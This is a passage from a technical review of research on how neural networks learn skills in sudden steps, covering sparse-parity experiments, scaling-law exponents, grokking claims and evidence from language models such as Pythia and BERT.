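At $a = 0.4$, the exponent for data is $0.4/1.4$, or about 0.29. Adding data helps less than adding weights because each new quantum is rarer than the one before. To halve the excess loss, a network must learn 5.7 times as many quanta. The rarest of these is 11.3 times as rare as the rarest it had learned before, so the dataset must be 11.3 times as large. Training time on fresh data has the same exponent if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

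Michaud and colleagues also drop the assumption that every missing quantum adds the same loss to each example that needs it. When missing a rare quantum adds more loss per example than missing a common one, the overall loss still approaches a power law with the same exponent, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Measured exponents and the optimiser

The experiments produced power laws, but the exponents often differed from the predicted ones. At $a = 0.4$, the exponent for training steps was about 0.45, well above the predicted 0.29. One reason is that rare tasks took fewer steps to learn than expected, with the number of steps growing as $p^{-0.81}$ instead of $p^{-1}$.

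That correction only raises the predicted exponent to 0.35. The limited number of tasks probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, each rarer than the last, and those after the first 100 would make up 12.7% of examples. With only 500 tasks, the last 400 make up 6.5%, so the loss falls faster than the formula predicts as the network runs out of tasks to learn.

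The measured exponent for size was lower than predicted for small values of $a$ and higher than predicted for large ones. The exponent for data was higher than predicted when $a$ was small. Michaud and colleagues tentatively attribute this to recording each network's loss at its lowest point, before the network had learned some of the rarer tasks. When they also counted tasks learned later, the number of tasks learned grew roughly as $D^{1/(a+1)}$, as predicted.

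Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that the optimiser also matters. They trained a two-layer network with Adam on two parities, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began making rapid progress on it just after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

They explain it with a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each slope. While the network is learning the common task, that task determines almost every sign. Once the network has learned it, the common task's slopes shrink to almost nothing and the rare task determines the signs. The weights then move just as fast as before, because the optimiser ignores the size of the slopes. Under plain SGD, the rare task's slopes are a tenth as large throughout, so learning it takes about ten times as long.

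If the network learns the tasks one at a time and each takes the same time, the number learned is proportional to the number of steps. The exponent for steps is then $a$, or 0.4 in the example, instead of 0.29. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parities with several settings of Adam, the best-performing settings tended to give exponents between these two predictions. The scaling exponent for training time therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the frequencies in the data.

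### Deriving the sudden rise

The quantization hypothesis assumes that networks learn each skill suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive this from the training equations of a simple model. Its output is

$$\sum_j u_j v_j\, g_j(x),$$

where $g_j$ gives the correct parity on examples of task $j$ and zero on all others. The parities are built in, so training only has to raise each product $r_j = u_j v_j$ to 1.

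The slope for $u_j$ is proportional to $v_j$ and vice versa, so each weight speeds up the other as it grows, as in the disjoint PolyNet. For the squared loss and very small steps, the solution after $t$ steps is

$$r_j(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_j(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_j t}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. If $r_j$ starts at one in a million, it spends the first 65% of the time it takes to reach 0.95 below 0.05. With a single weight per skill in place of the product, the strength would rise fastest at the very start, and there would be no plateau.

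The frequency $p_j$ only multiplies time, so every skill follows the same curve at a different speed. At $a = 0.4$, the tenth skill takes 25 times as long as the first.

The model has the same exponents for size, data and training time as the quantization hypothesis, and Nam and colleagues prove when each of them applies. They add an exponent for compute, defined as size multiplied by training time. A given amount of compute lowers the loss the most if the model trains just long enough to learn the last skill it has room for. The exponent for compute is then $a/(a+2)$, which is 0.17 at $a = 0.4$. Halving the excess loss requires a model 5.7 times as large, trained for 11.3 times as long, which is 64 times the compute.

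A real network has to discover the parities that this model is given from the start. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues adjusted the model to match a two-layer network trained on one parity of 3 bits out of 32. In the adjusted model, training was 22 times slower, and each skill needed 800 examples and 4 hidden neurons. With no further fitting, the model predicted fairly well when a network would learn each of five such parities as training time, data or width increased. In a transformer trained on five parities with $a = 0.9$, the time at which the $j$-th skill appeared grew as $j^{1.9}$, as the model also predicted.

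The model matched the two-layer networks less well in the details. The networks took longer than the model to finish learning each skill, because several neurons contributed to it and some of those learned slowly. Results for narrow networks varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their few neurons for a rare skill before a common one.

A larger gap is that the solvable model uses the factor of 22 in place of the whole search for the relevant bits. In that model, multiplying weights from two layers is enough to make learning sudden, even with nothing to search for.

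### Skills that build on other skills

In all of this work, the tasks are independent of one another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the task so that several control bits can be on at once, and the label is the parity of all the bits that belong to the active tasks. Their main experiment had four simple tasks, each with its own 4 relevant bits out of 64. With all four control bits on, the network has to compute the parity of 16 bits.

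Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the simple tasks and the 16-bit task, 27 learned the 16-bit task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 other networks trained on the 16-bit task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

There are about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that can already compute the four short parities only has to multiply their results to get the 16-bit parity. The simple tasks therefore work like the lower terms of a staircase target, except that they come as separate examples. This goes against the original quantization model, in which removing the other tasks from the training data could only help the remaining task, by leaving it more capacity and more examples.

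The results above are for networks with two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit task from the mixture, and they took much longer. This fits the idea that the first layer computes the short parities and the second combines them. But networks with one hidden layer still learned faster from the mixture than from the 16-bit task alone, so part of the benefit must have another source. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that specialised systems often need no broad training. Self-driving cars, for example, don't have to learn from a large collection of text.

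They also tested whether separate skills occupy separate neurons. They trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore one family's combined task with brief retraining. In many networks, brief retraining also partly restored the other family's combined task. The overlap varied widely between runs. Two skills can therefore be distinct in a network's behaviour without using separate neurons.

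Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, used parities to study both independent and dependent skills. They first trained a network on 64 independent two-bit parities, with the $j$th task appearing at a frequency proportional to $1/j$. The loss on each task dropped sharply, while the drop in total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, and it ranged from −0.63 to −0.77 in four repeat runs, so frequency was an important influence on the order but not the only one.

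Dependent tasks come next in the hierarchy. Each one combines its own parity with the answer to a "parent" task using NAND, which is off only when both inputs are on. The network receives the input bits and an arbitrary label for the task, but no information about which tasks depend on which.

A task with two parts can also have more than one drop in its loss. The NAND of two random bits is on three quarters of the time, so a network that can compute neither bit has a loss of at least 0.81 bits. If it can compute one of them, the average loss falls to 0.5 bits. Half the time that bit is off, so the output is certain to be on. The rest of the time the output depends on the other bit and is equally likely to be on or off.

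Minniti and colleagues observed this level in one of 32 tasks. Each task combined a single bit with a 3-bit parity shared among eight tasks. The network had largely learned the single bit by step 750. Its loss on this task then stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps, until it learned the shared parity. This is one task from one run, and the loss alone does not show that the network computes the two parts separately.

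A parent task does not always come first. In a hierarchy with two levels, the researchers varied how often the dependent, or "child", tasks appeared relative to their parents, and recorded the order of learning for 96 pairs over three runs:

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the child came first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

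When the child task is common enough, the network usually learns it without first learning the parent. A network can therefore learn the same tasks in a different order on a different dataset. Minniti and colleagues summarise this by modelling learning time as proportional to $\kappa/p$, where $p$ is the task's frequency and $\kappa$ is its difficulty given what the network has already learned. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, each additional level increased learning time by only about 14% once they had accounted for frequency.

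They also measured scaling laws for hierarchical tasks at three values of $a$. They compared ten network widths on 504 tasks to measure scaling with size. To measure scaling with data, they followed a single training run at each value of $a$ and fitted the exponent to the middle part of the run, then to the earlier and later halves of that part.

| $a$, also the predicted size exponent | Measured size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent | Earlier half | Later half |
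|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The size exponents agree closely with the prediction. The data exponents look reasonable over the whole interval, but they fall so much from the first half to the second that the curve has no stable slope. A good fit over one chosen stretch of training is therefore weak evidence for a power law.

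### Looking for quanta in a number-naming model

With parity, the researchers know the skills in advance. Minniti and colleagues also looked for skills in a small transformer that writes numbers as English words (346 becomes "three hundred forty six"). They trained it on just 300 numbers of one to six digits.

To find candidate quanta, they estimated how much each training update helped each word prediction. They then looked for groups of predictions that improved over the same period, which gave 13 candidates. A simplified model built from these candidates had about 36% of the transformer's weights and chose the same next word 84.7% of the time. Candidates that appeared later in training tended to be used in fewer predictions, as the theory predicts.

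The search allowed each prediction only to use a candidate fully or not at all, so it could not test whether the skills are discrete. With this restriction, the candidates accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in each layer, compared with 75% to 79% for an unrestricted method with the same number of components. The all-or-nothing description therefore captures a good part of the transformer's learning but still misses much of it.

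In a second experiment, the researchers wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta by hand and trained a network with that structure. They then used its intermediate results as extra training targets for an ordinary ten-layer transformer. The share of numbers the transformer named correctly rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. For numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3002, the share rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. Like the chain-of-thought results on parity, this shows that intermediate targets help. It provides little evidence about the 13 candidates from the first experiment, because the targets came from the handwritten program.

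### What the task builds in

Multitask sparse parity satisfies most of the quantization hypothesis by design. Each example uses exactly one skill, and a control bit identifies it. Ordinary text has no such labels, and predicting a single word may use many skills at once. Each skill is also close to all-or-nothing because it is a parity. The experiments show that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth curve, but a smooth curve could equally well come from skills that improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete.

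Every task is a parity of 3 bits out of 100, so the tasks are equally difficult and frequency alone can decide the order in which the network learns them. By the $n^{k-1}$ rule, a task with 4 relevant bits would need roughly 100 times as many examples as a 3-bit task. Even if it were the most common task, it would take about as long to learn as the 27th most common 3-bit task.

Unequal difficulty also changes the exponents. In Minniti and colleagues' formula, the size exponent falls from $a$ to $a/(1+\delta)$ if the number of weights a skill needs grows with its rank $j$ as $j^\delta$. With $a = 0.4$ and $\delta = 1$, the exponent is 0.2, the same as for equally difficult skills with $a = 0.2$. Inferring the skill frequencies from a measured exponent therefore requires knowing something about the skills' difficulty.

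The derivation also treats network size and data as separate limits, where the scarcer one determines how many skills the network learns. This is inaccurate even for parity, where Edelman and colleagues found that width can make up for missing data.

Finally, the loss follows a power law because the researchers chose task frequencies that follow one. Minniti and colleagues suggest how such frequencies might arise in natural data. If skills form a tree in which each level has twice as many skills as the one above, and each skill is used 1/2.64 as often as those one level up, the frequencies follow a power law with $a = 0.4$. But the factors of 2 and 2.64 are also assumptions, and nobody has measured them for language.

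Other mechanisms can also produce realistic exponents. If frequencies are proportional to $1/j$, as in Zipf's law for words, then $a$ is 0 and the quantization model predicts a size exponent of 0, meaning that performance improves with model size more slowly than any power law. In DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments on language models, the exponent was about 0.34. Liu and colleagues obtained the same 0.34 from $1/j$ frequencies in a model with more skills than weights, where skills have to share weights and learning one can help or harm another.

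## Whether language models learn in sudden steps

When a network learns 500 parities, its total loss falls smoothly even though the loss on each task drops suddenly. The total loss of a language model is smooth too, and it may also hide many sudden steps. If language models learn the way the parity networks do, researchers should find the following:

- The loss on particular tokens or skills drops abruptly as models get larger or train for longer.
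- The total loss follows smooth power laws, and the exponents for size and data are related as the quantization hypothesis predicts.
- Models learn the components of a skill before the skill itself.
- Something inside a model changes before its performance does, as the relevant weights do during a parity plateau.

### Single tokens across model sizes

Michaud and colleagues looked for sudden steps in Pythia, a series of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. They measured the loss of seven models on roughly 10 million tokens of test text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back.

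The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so each doubling in size reduced the loss by about 5.6%. This exponent is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and coauthors measured in 2020. The largest model did not fit the trend, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the estimate. The omission is notable because scaling laws are mainly used to predict how larger models will perform.

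In multitask parity, the loss on an example is close to 1 bit if the network has not learned the task and close to 0 if it has. Pythia's losses did not split into two groups like this. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,024.

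This shows that text is unlike the toy dataset, but it doesn't rule out all-or-nothing skills. Tokens differ in how predictable they are even for a perfect model. A comma can be nearly certain, while the name of a new character is always hard to guess. Losses would therefore spread over a wide range even if a model had learned each skill either fully or not at all.

Following the same token across models of different sizes is more informative. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one size and changed little otherwise, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on several. If a prediction uses ten quanta and models acquire them at ten different sizes, the loss on that token will seem to improve gradually.

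Polygenic tokens reconcile the hypothesis with the data but make it hard to test, because a gradual curve could come from many small steps or from none. Michaud and colleagues accept that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. The abrupt curves are also inconclusive, because there was only one training run for each size. A drop may be a chance difference between two runs, and some large chance differences are likely among 10 million tokens. Training several models of each size would show which drops are real.

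They also tried to identify the quanta directly. If a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, the gradients of the loss on those predictions should point in similar directions. So they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model continued a numbered sequence.

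Under the theory, an exponent of 0.083 means that the size of the $j$-th largest group should fall as $j^{-1.083}$. Michaud and colleagues measured a rate of about $j^{-1.24}$ and put the uncertainty in that exponent at 0.2 or more. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows size exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Pythia's 0.083 and Chinchilla's 0.34, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory. On multitask parity, where the true rate was $j^{-1.4}$, the same method gave about $j^{-1.1}$.

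### Whether the exponents fit together

The quantization hypothesis also predicts that the data exponent is $a/(a+1)$, where $a$ is the size exponent. For Pythia this gives $0.083/1.083$, or about 0.077, and the hypothesis predicts the same exponent for training steps. Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss fell as several Pythia models trained and found exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, all below the prediction.

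The domino effect that parity networks showed with the Adam optimiser can't explain the shortfall, because it would raise the predicted exponent to 0.083. This is only a rough check, because the loss during a single run also depends on how the learning rate changes, and a small model may lack the capacity for new quanta late in training, which would flatten its loss curve.

Results from other studies are mixed. The theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent, and most of the 2019 results from Rosenfeld and coauthors meet this condition. The Chinchilla exponents are slightly closer to $a/(a+1)$ than to the equal exponents that some other theories predict. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the published results are too messy to support or contradict their model.

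Small exponents make the test especially hard. At $a = 0.083$, the competing predictions for the data exponent are 0.077 and 0.083, a gap about as large as the difference between the Pythia and Kaplan measurements of the size exponent. At Chinchilla's 0.34, the predictions are 0.25 and 0.34, which would be much easier to tell apart.

### Sudden drops during training

Researchers can avoid chance differences between runs by following one model as it trains. The best-known example concerns induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, the induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway".

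Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form within a short window of training, during which models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. The timing did not match any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition.

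They also compared predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the change. Afterwards, the model was worse at predicting a token when the text departed from an earlier pattern, for example if "Mrs" was now followed by a different name. A copying rule would produce these errors, so they help to identify the mechanism, although the comparison was informal. The comparison also shows that the total loss can hide opposite changes on different tokens.

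In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, three times on Wikipedia and books, starting from different random weights each time. In every run the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, a small part of the 300,000 steps they analysed.

To find out what changed, they tracked two measures. The internal measure was how accurately the model's attention linked each word to the word it depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. The external measure was the model's score on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

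The attention measure rose sharply as the loss began to drop, then levelled off. The BLiMP score began its sharp rise slightly later, while the loss was still falling. An internal change therefore came before the visible ability, as in parity. But this change began at the same time as the drop in loss, whereas in a parity network the relevant weights grow for a long time before the loss falls.

Chen and colleagues then added a penalty during training for attention between grammatically related words, and the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that the attention pattern matters. However, the penalty may have harmed the model's grammar simply by cutting off information that any method would need.

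Other versions of the experiment suggest that the attention pattern competes with another strategy. With the penalty, the loss dropped suddenly at an earlier point, around 6,000 steps, as the model learned this alternative. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model did better for a while than one trained without it, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. A network learning a pure parity from fresh data has no alternative strategy of this kind.

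### Drops that the average hides

Most of a language model's training has no visible drop in the total loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to look for smaller ones. Splitting the loss by token is a start, but one token may depend on several skills that improve at different times. POLCA therefore also splits the loss by direction of movement in the space of weights. It works in three steps:

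1. At regular checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Each direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights.
2. For each token and each direction, estimate how much the movement along that direction changed the loss on that token. This is roughly the slope in that direction times the distance moved, with a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training to get a curve for each token and direction, then group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

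The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Predicting a digit of the answer requires adding the right pair of digits and sometimes carrying a 1 from the previous column. The table compares POLCA with methods that group tokens by simpler curves. A group has a hidden breakthrough if its curve bends most sharply after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

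| Curves used to group the tokens | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA had no information about which tokens involved carrying, but it found a group made up almost entirely of carries. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because the table reports each method's best group and POLCA forms a separate set of groups for every direction. But even among the groups from the first two directions, one was about 90% carries.

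The figure of 35.5% is harder to interpret. The criterion finds the sharpest bend in a curve without requiring it to be large, so a slight late bend counts as a breakthrough. A fall in loss along one direction can also offset a rise along another, leaving the model's loss on the token unchanged. It is then doubtful whether the model has learned anything new.

The second test used a transformer with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions in which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predictions of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss moved in opposite ways for two similar constructions: noun phrases that rename the previous noun, as in "Paris, the capital", and noun phrases in a list. Kangaslahti and colleagues applied the method only to small models because it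 needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. They also consider how best to choose the directions an open question.

### Components before combinations

Liu, Sun and colleagues (*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026) studied the order in which much larger models learn tasks. They used checkpoints of ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They tested the models on 91 short tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", another is to put a word in capitals, and the composite of the two is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80%.

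The models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then changes of case, changes of word form, translation and the harder composites. Two models from the same developers, one trained mainly on natural language and the other with a focus on code, had a correlation of 0.87.

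This agreement depends on using the same threshold for every model. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best accuracy, the correlations fell substantially. They argue that a relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its low maximum early without being able to do the task. Even with the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tied for last in its order, which may raise the correlation if most models fail the same tasks.

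In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its two components. They learned it before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order were random, the composite would come last a third of the time. The real baseline is higher because ties also counted as the expected order.

Models would tend to learn composites after their components even if learning the components didn't help them learn the composite. Suppose a model forms "running" correctly 90% of the time and capitalises correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. It will get "RUNNING" right 81% of the time. To reach 80% on the composite, it needs about 89% on each component, so it will reach 80% on the components first, even if all three accuracies rise smoothly together.

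The parity experiments on narrow AI tested dependence more directly, by removing the simple tasks from the training data. Liu and colleagues could not do the same because they worked with models that other organisations had already trained. The 22 exceptions are consistent with the parity results of Minniti and colleagues, whose networks usually learned a dependent task before its parent if the dependent task was common enough.

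For each task, Liu and colleagues also recorded the model's average internal state just before it gave a correct answer. Tasks with similar internal states had similar learning curves, and they used this similarity to predict the curves of held-out composite tasks fairly well. However, they recorded these states only for prompts that a model answered correctly, so the method cannot detect a skill before it shows up in correct answers.

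The study provides little evidence about whether learning was sudden, because the checkpoints were typically tens of billions of tokens apart and each answer was scored as entirely right or wrong. Minniti and colleagues add that even a real jump in performance on a task does not show that the model has learned a single computation, since several partial changes could together produce the jump.

### Claims of grokking in pretraining

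Grokking is harder to define for a language model than for a parity network trained on a fixed dataset. Pretraining, a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, usually uses most of that text only once, and researchers then test the model on other tasks.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) claim to have found "local grokking" in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They compared ten checkpoints, using 10,000 pretraining samples and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas, including mathematics and code. They counted a pretraining sample as memorised once its loss stayed low and close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then gave it the test questions.

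Li and colleagues grouped the pretraining samples by when the model memorised them, grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, and paired samples with questions on similar subjects. In the groups they present, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching training samples had levelled off. They did not find grokking in the usual sense, where a model fits most of the training data first and answers most test questions correctly only later.

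This is weak evidence of grokking. If a group contains only questions that became consistently correct at a certain checkpoint, its accuracy must rise there, even if the model improved gradually overall. A low training loss also isn't evidence of memorisation here. Li and colleagues point out that the loss on a sample can level off before the model has seen that sample, because it has learned from similar text. In that case, the low loss is a form of generalisation.

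OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small subnetworks ("experts") and uses only a few for each input. Li and colleagues found that after the training loss levelled off, related inputs increasingly used the same experts. Two measures of this sharing had absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with test accuracy. The increased sharing may be a kind of hidden progress, but the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

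Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li and colleagues for having no validation set and for fine-tuning the model before testing it, which makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining. Their own study measured grammar with BLiMP, without fine-tuning. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text over 2,000 steps.

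For each sentence pair, they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. They then measured how much later the model reached 80% accuracy on the unexposed pairs than on the exposed ones. The results for three runs of the 60-million-weight model were as follows:

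| Grammar test | Delay in steps | Runs with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" with raising verbs | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

A delay was significant if it was longer than nearly all the delays from 1,000 random splits of the same sentence pairs into groups of the same sizes. Only these six of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs met the study's conditions, which included reaching 80% accuracy within the 2,000 steps. Muckatira and colleagues left the set with no delay out of their main analysis, but it should be counted, so the result is a delay in five of the six sets.

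The random splits rule out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. Phrases that appear word for word in a sample of web text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. The delay is also much shorter than in grokking on parity, since both groups improved within the same short stretch of early training. The unexposed phrases also followed grammar rules that the model could learn from other sentences.

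Both studies cite a study by Lv and coauthors, who argue that language models learn to copy text in a way that resembles grokking. According to Li and colleagues, that study trained a transformer with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens. It is the closest to the research on induction heads because it also concerns one well-defined ability.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how much grokking adds even where it clearly happens. It studied transformers outside pretraining, on tasks that require combining facts, and found that they followed the same internal reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked. It concludes that grokking brings memorised facts into a circuit that already exists. Given enough examples of combined facts, a model performed just as well if training stopped as soon as it fitted the training set.

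### Sudden learning or all-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden abilities reported in large language models are a product of how researchers score them. If an answer earns credit only when it is entirely correct, steady improvement can look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability:

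| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If per-token accuracy rises steadily with model size, a score that counts only fully correct answers will barely change across the smaller models and then rise steeply. Giving credit for each correct token would show the steady improvement.

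A chess task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, shows how gradual progress can underlie a jump. Chen and colleagues report that only large models could reliably find a move that gives checkmate, but that among smaller models, the ability to choose legal moves improved steadily with size. Choosing a legal move and finding checkmate are different skills, so the jump is not purely a result of how the task was scored.

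The usual reply is to repeat the measurement with a continuous score. The sudden drop in BERT was in the training loss, which already gives partial credit for assigning the correct word a higher probability. Chen and colleagues also found the transitions with continuous versions of their other measures, and when they plotted the measures against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. Muckatira and colleagues used the difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence, which on most of their tests generally rose over the same period as accuracy. That confirms that the models' grammar improved, but not that it improved suddenly, because a continuous score can rise gradually.

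Parity is a clear case in which changing the score does not remove the jump. If a predictor gives each of its answers a probability equal to its overall accuracy, the accuracies in the earlier disjoint PolyNet example correspond to losses of 0.998, 0.926 and 0.347 bits at times 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Like the accuracy, the loss stays almost flat for most of training and then drops sharply, as it did on each task in multitask parity.

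But parity also supports part of the objection. The relevant weights grow smoothly during training, yet this progress barely affects any score of the final answer, which is a single bit. If the network had to write out the intermediate products, the same progress would earn partial credit. So how suddenly a skill seems to appear depends partly on which steps the output includes.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every sudden change during training, because the loss itself drops suddenly in BERT. It remains a strong explanation for apparent jumps between models of different sizes, which it was originally proposed to explain. The Pythia analysis avoids all-or-nothing scoring by using the loss on single tokens. It found that improvement was typically gradual, and its evidence for abrupt cases comes from one training run per model size. No study has yet measured how much of a language model's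 total improvement comes from sudden steps.

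## The argument from parity to language models, premise by premise

The evidence from language models themselves doesn't settle whether they learn the way parity networks do. Much of the case for applying the parity results to them therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Parity isolates a real part of learning: finding features whose parts give no signal on their own.
2. Natural data contain such features.
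3. The way small networks find them carries over to other architectures, optimisers and input distributions.
4. The rest of a language model's training does not swamp this process.

If all four premises are true, we can learn something about language models from the training dynamics of parity networks. The conclusion depends on every premise, so it can be doubtful even when each one looks likely. If the premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. Using parity to decide what to look for in a language model needs much less evidence than using it to predict how long a plateau will last.

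### Features whose parts give no signal

A learner that works from averages gets no benefit from finding only some of the relevant bits, whatever network it uses. Once it has found them all, the rule is simple, so parity separates the difficulty of finding features from the difficulty of using them.

The argument's weak point is that the zero signal depends on the inputs as well as the rule. Each relevant bit is uncorrelated with the label because the other bits are balanced and independent. Real data rarely have either property exactly, so parity is an idealized limiting case.

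A limiting case like parity can still be informative about similar problems. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes about a million examples, so for a skill that appears rarely in the data, a correlation that small is effectively zero for much of training. The results on leaps also cover targets that give some partial signal but still require a learner to find two or three new bits at once. So the premise is sound if it means that parity is the extreme end of a range of problems that actually arise in training by gradient descent.

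### Whether language contains such features

Barak and colleagues asked in 2022 how far tasks in areas such as language processing and program synthesis contain parity-like subtasks that require an exhaustive search. They left the question open, and nobody has measured the extent.

At least one such subtask does occur in ordinary text. The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is a check digit, which publishers calculate from the other twelve. If one of the digits that vary between books is missing and could equally be anything from 0 to 9, all ten values of the check digit are equally likely. Parity has the same property, with two possible values instead of ten. But check digits make up a tiny part of text, and the relevant digits are next to each other, so a model hardly has to search for them.

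More common patterns tend to resemble parity less on closer inspection. Negation resembles it in that each "not" reverses the meaning and two cancel out, but sentences rarely contain several, so each negation is informative on its own. Suppose a sentence has three places for a negation and each is independently filled 10% of the time. The overall meaning is negative 82% of the time when a given place is filled and 18% of the time when it is empty.

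Grammatical agreement stops being a parity problem for a language model for a different reason. A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, which is a parity of two bits. A classifier sorting correct sentences from incorrect ones can't do it from either word alone. But a language model is trained mostly on correct sentences, and it predicts a verb that comes after the subject, so it only has to learn how the verb's form depends on that one earlier word.

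These examples support the view that parity is an artificial worst case that natural tasks rarely resemble. Children learn language from ordinary exposure, which also suggests that its structure can be learned in stages that each bring some benefit.

However, text also records the results of reasoning, such as the answer to a puzzle, a move in a chess game, or the output of a program, often without the steps that led to them. If a result depends on many facts and the text omits the intermediate conclusions, a model that learns from the result alone may face a problem close to parity. The short answers in the chain-of-thought experiments were an artificial version of this. It is unknown how often this happens in real training text, or whether other passages supply the missing steps.

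One conjecture is that if training on text involves problems like parity, language models probably fall short of the best solution their data allow. This clearly happens with parity itself, where a few dozen examples can identify a long parity that gradient descent has no realistic chance of finding.

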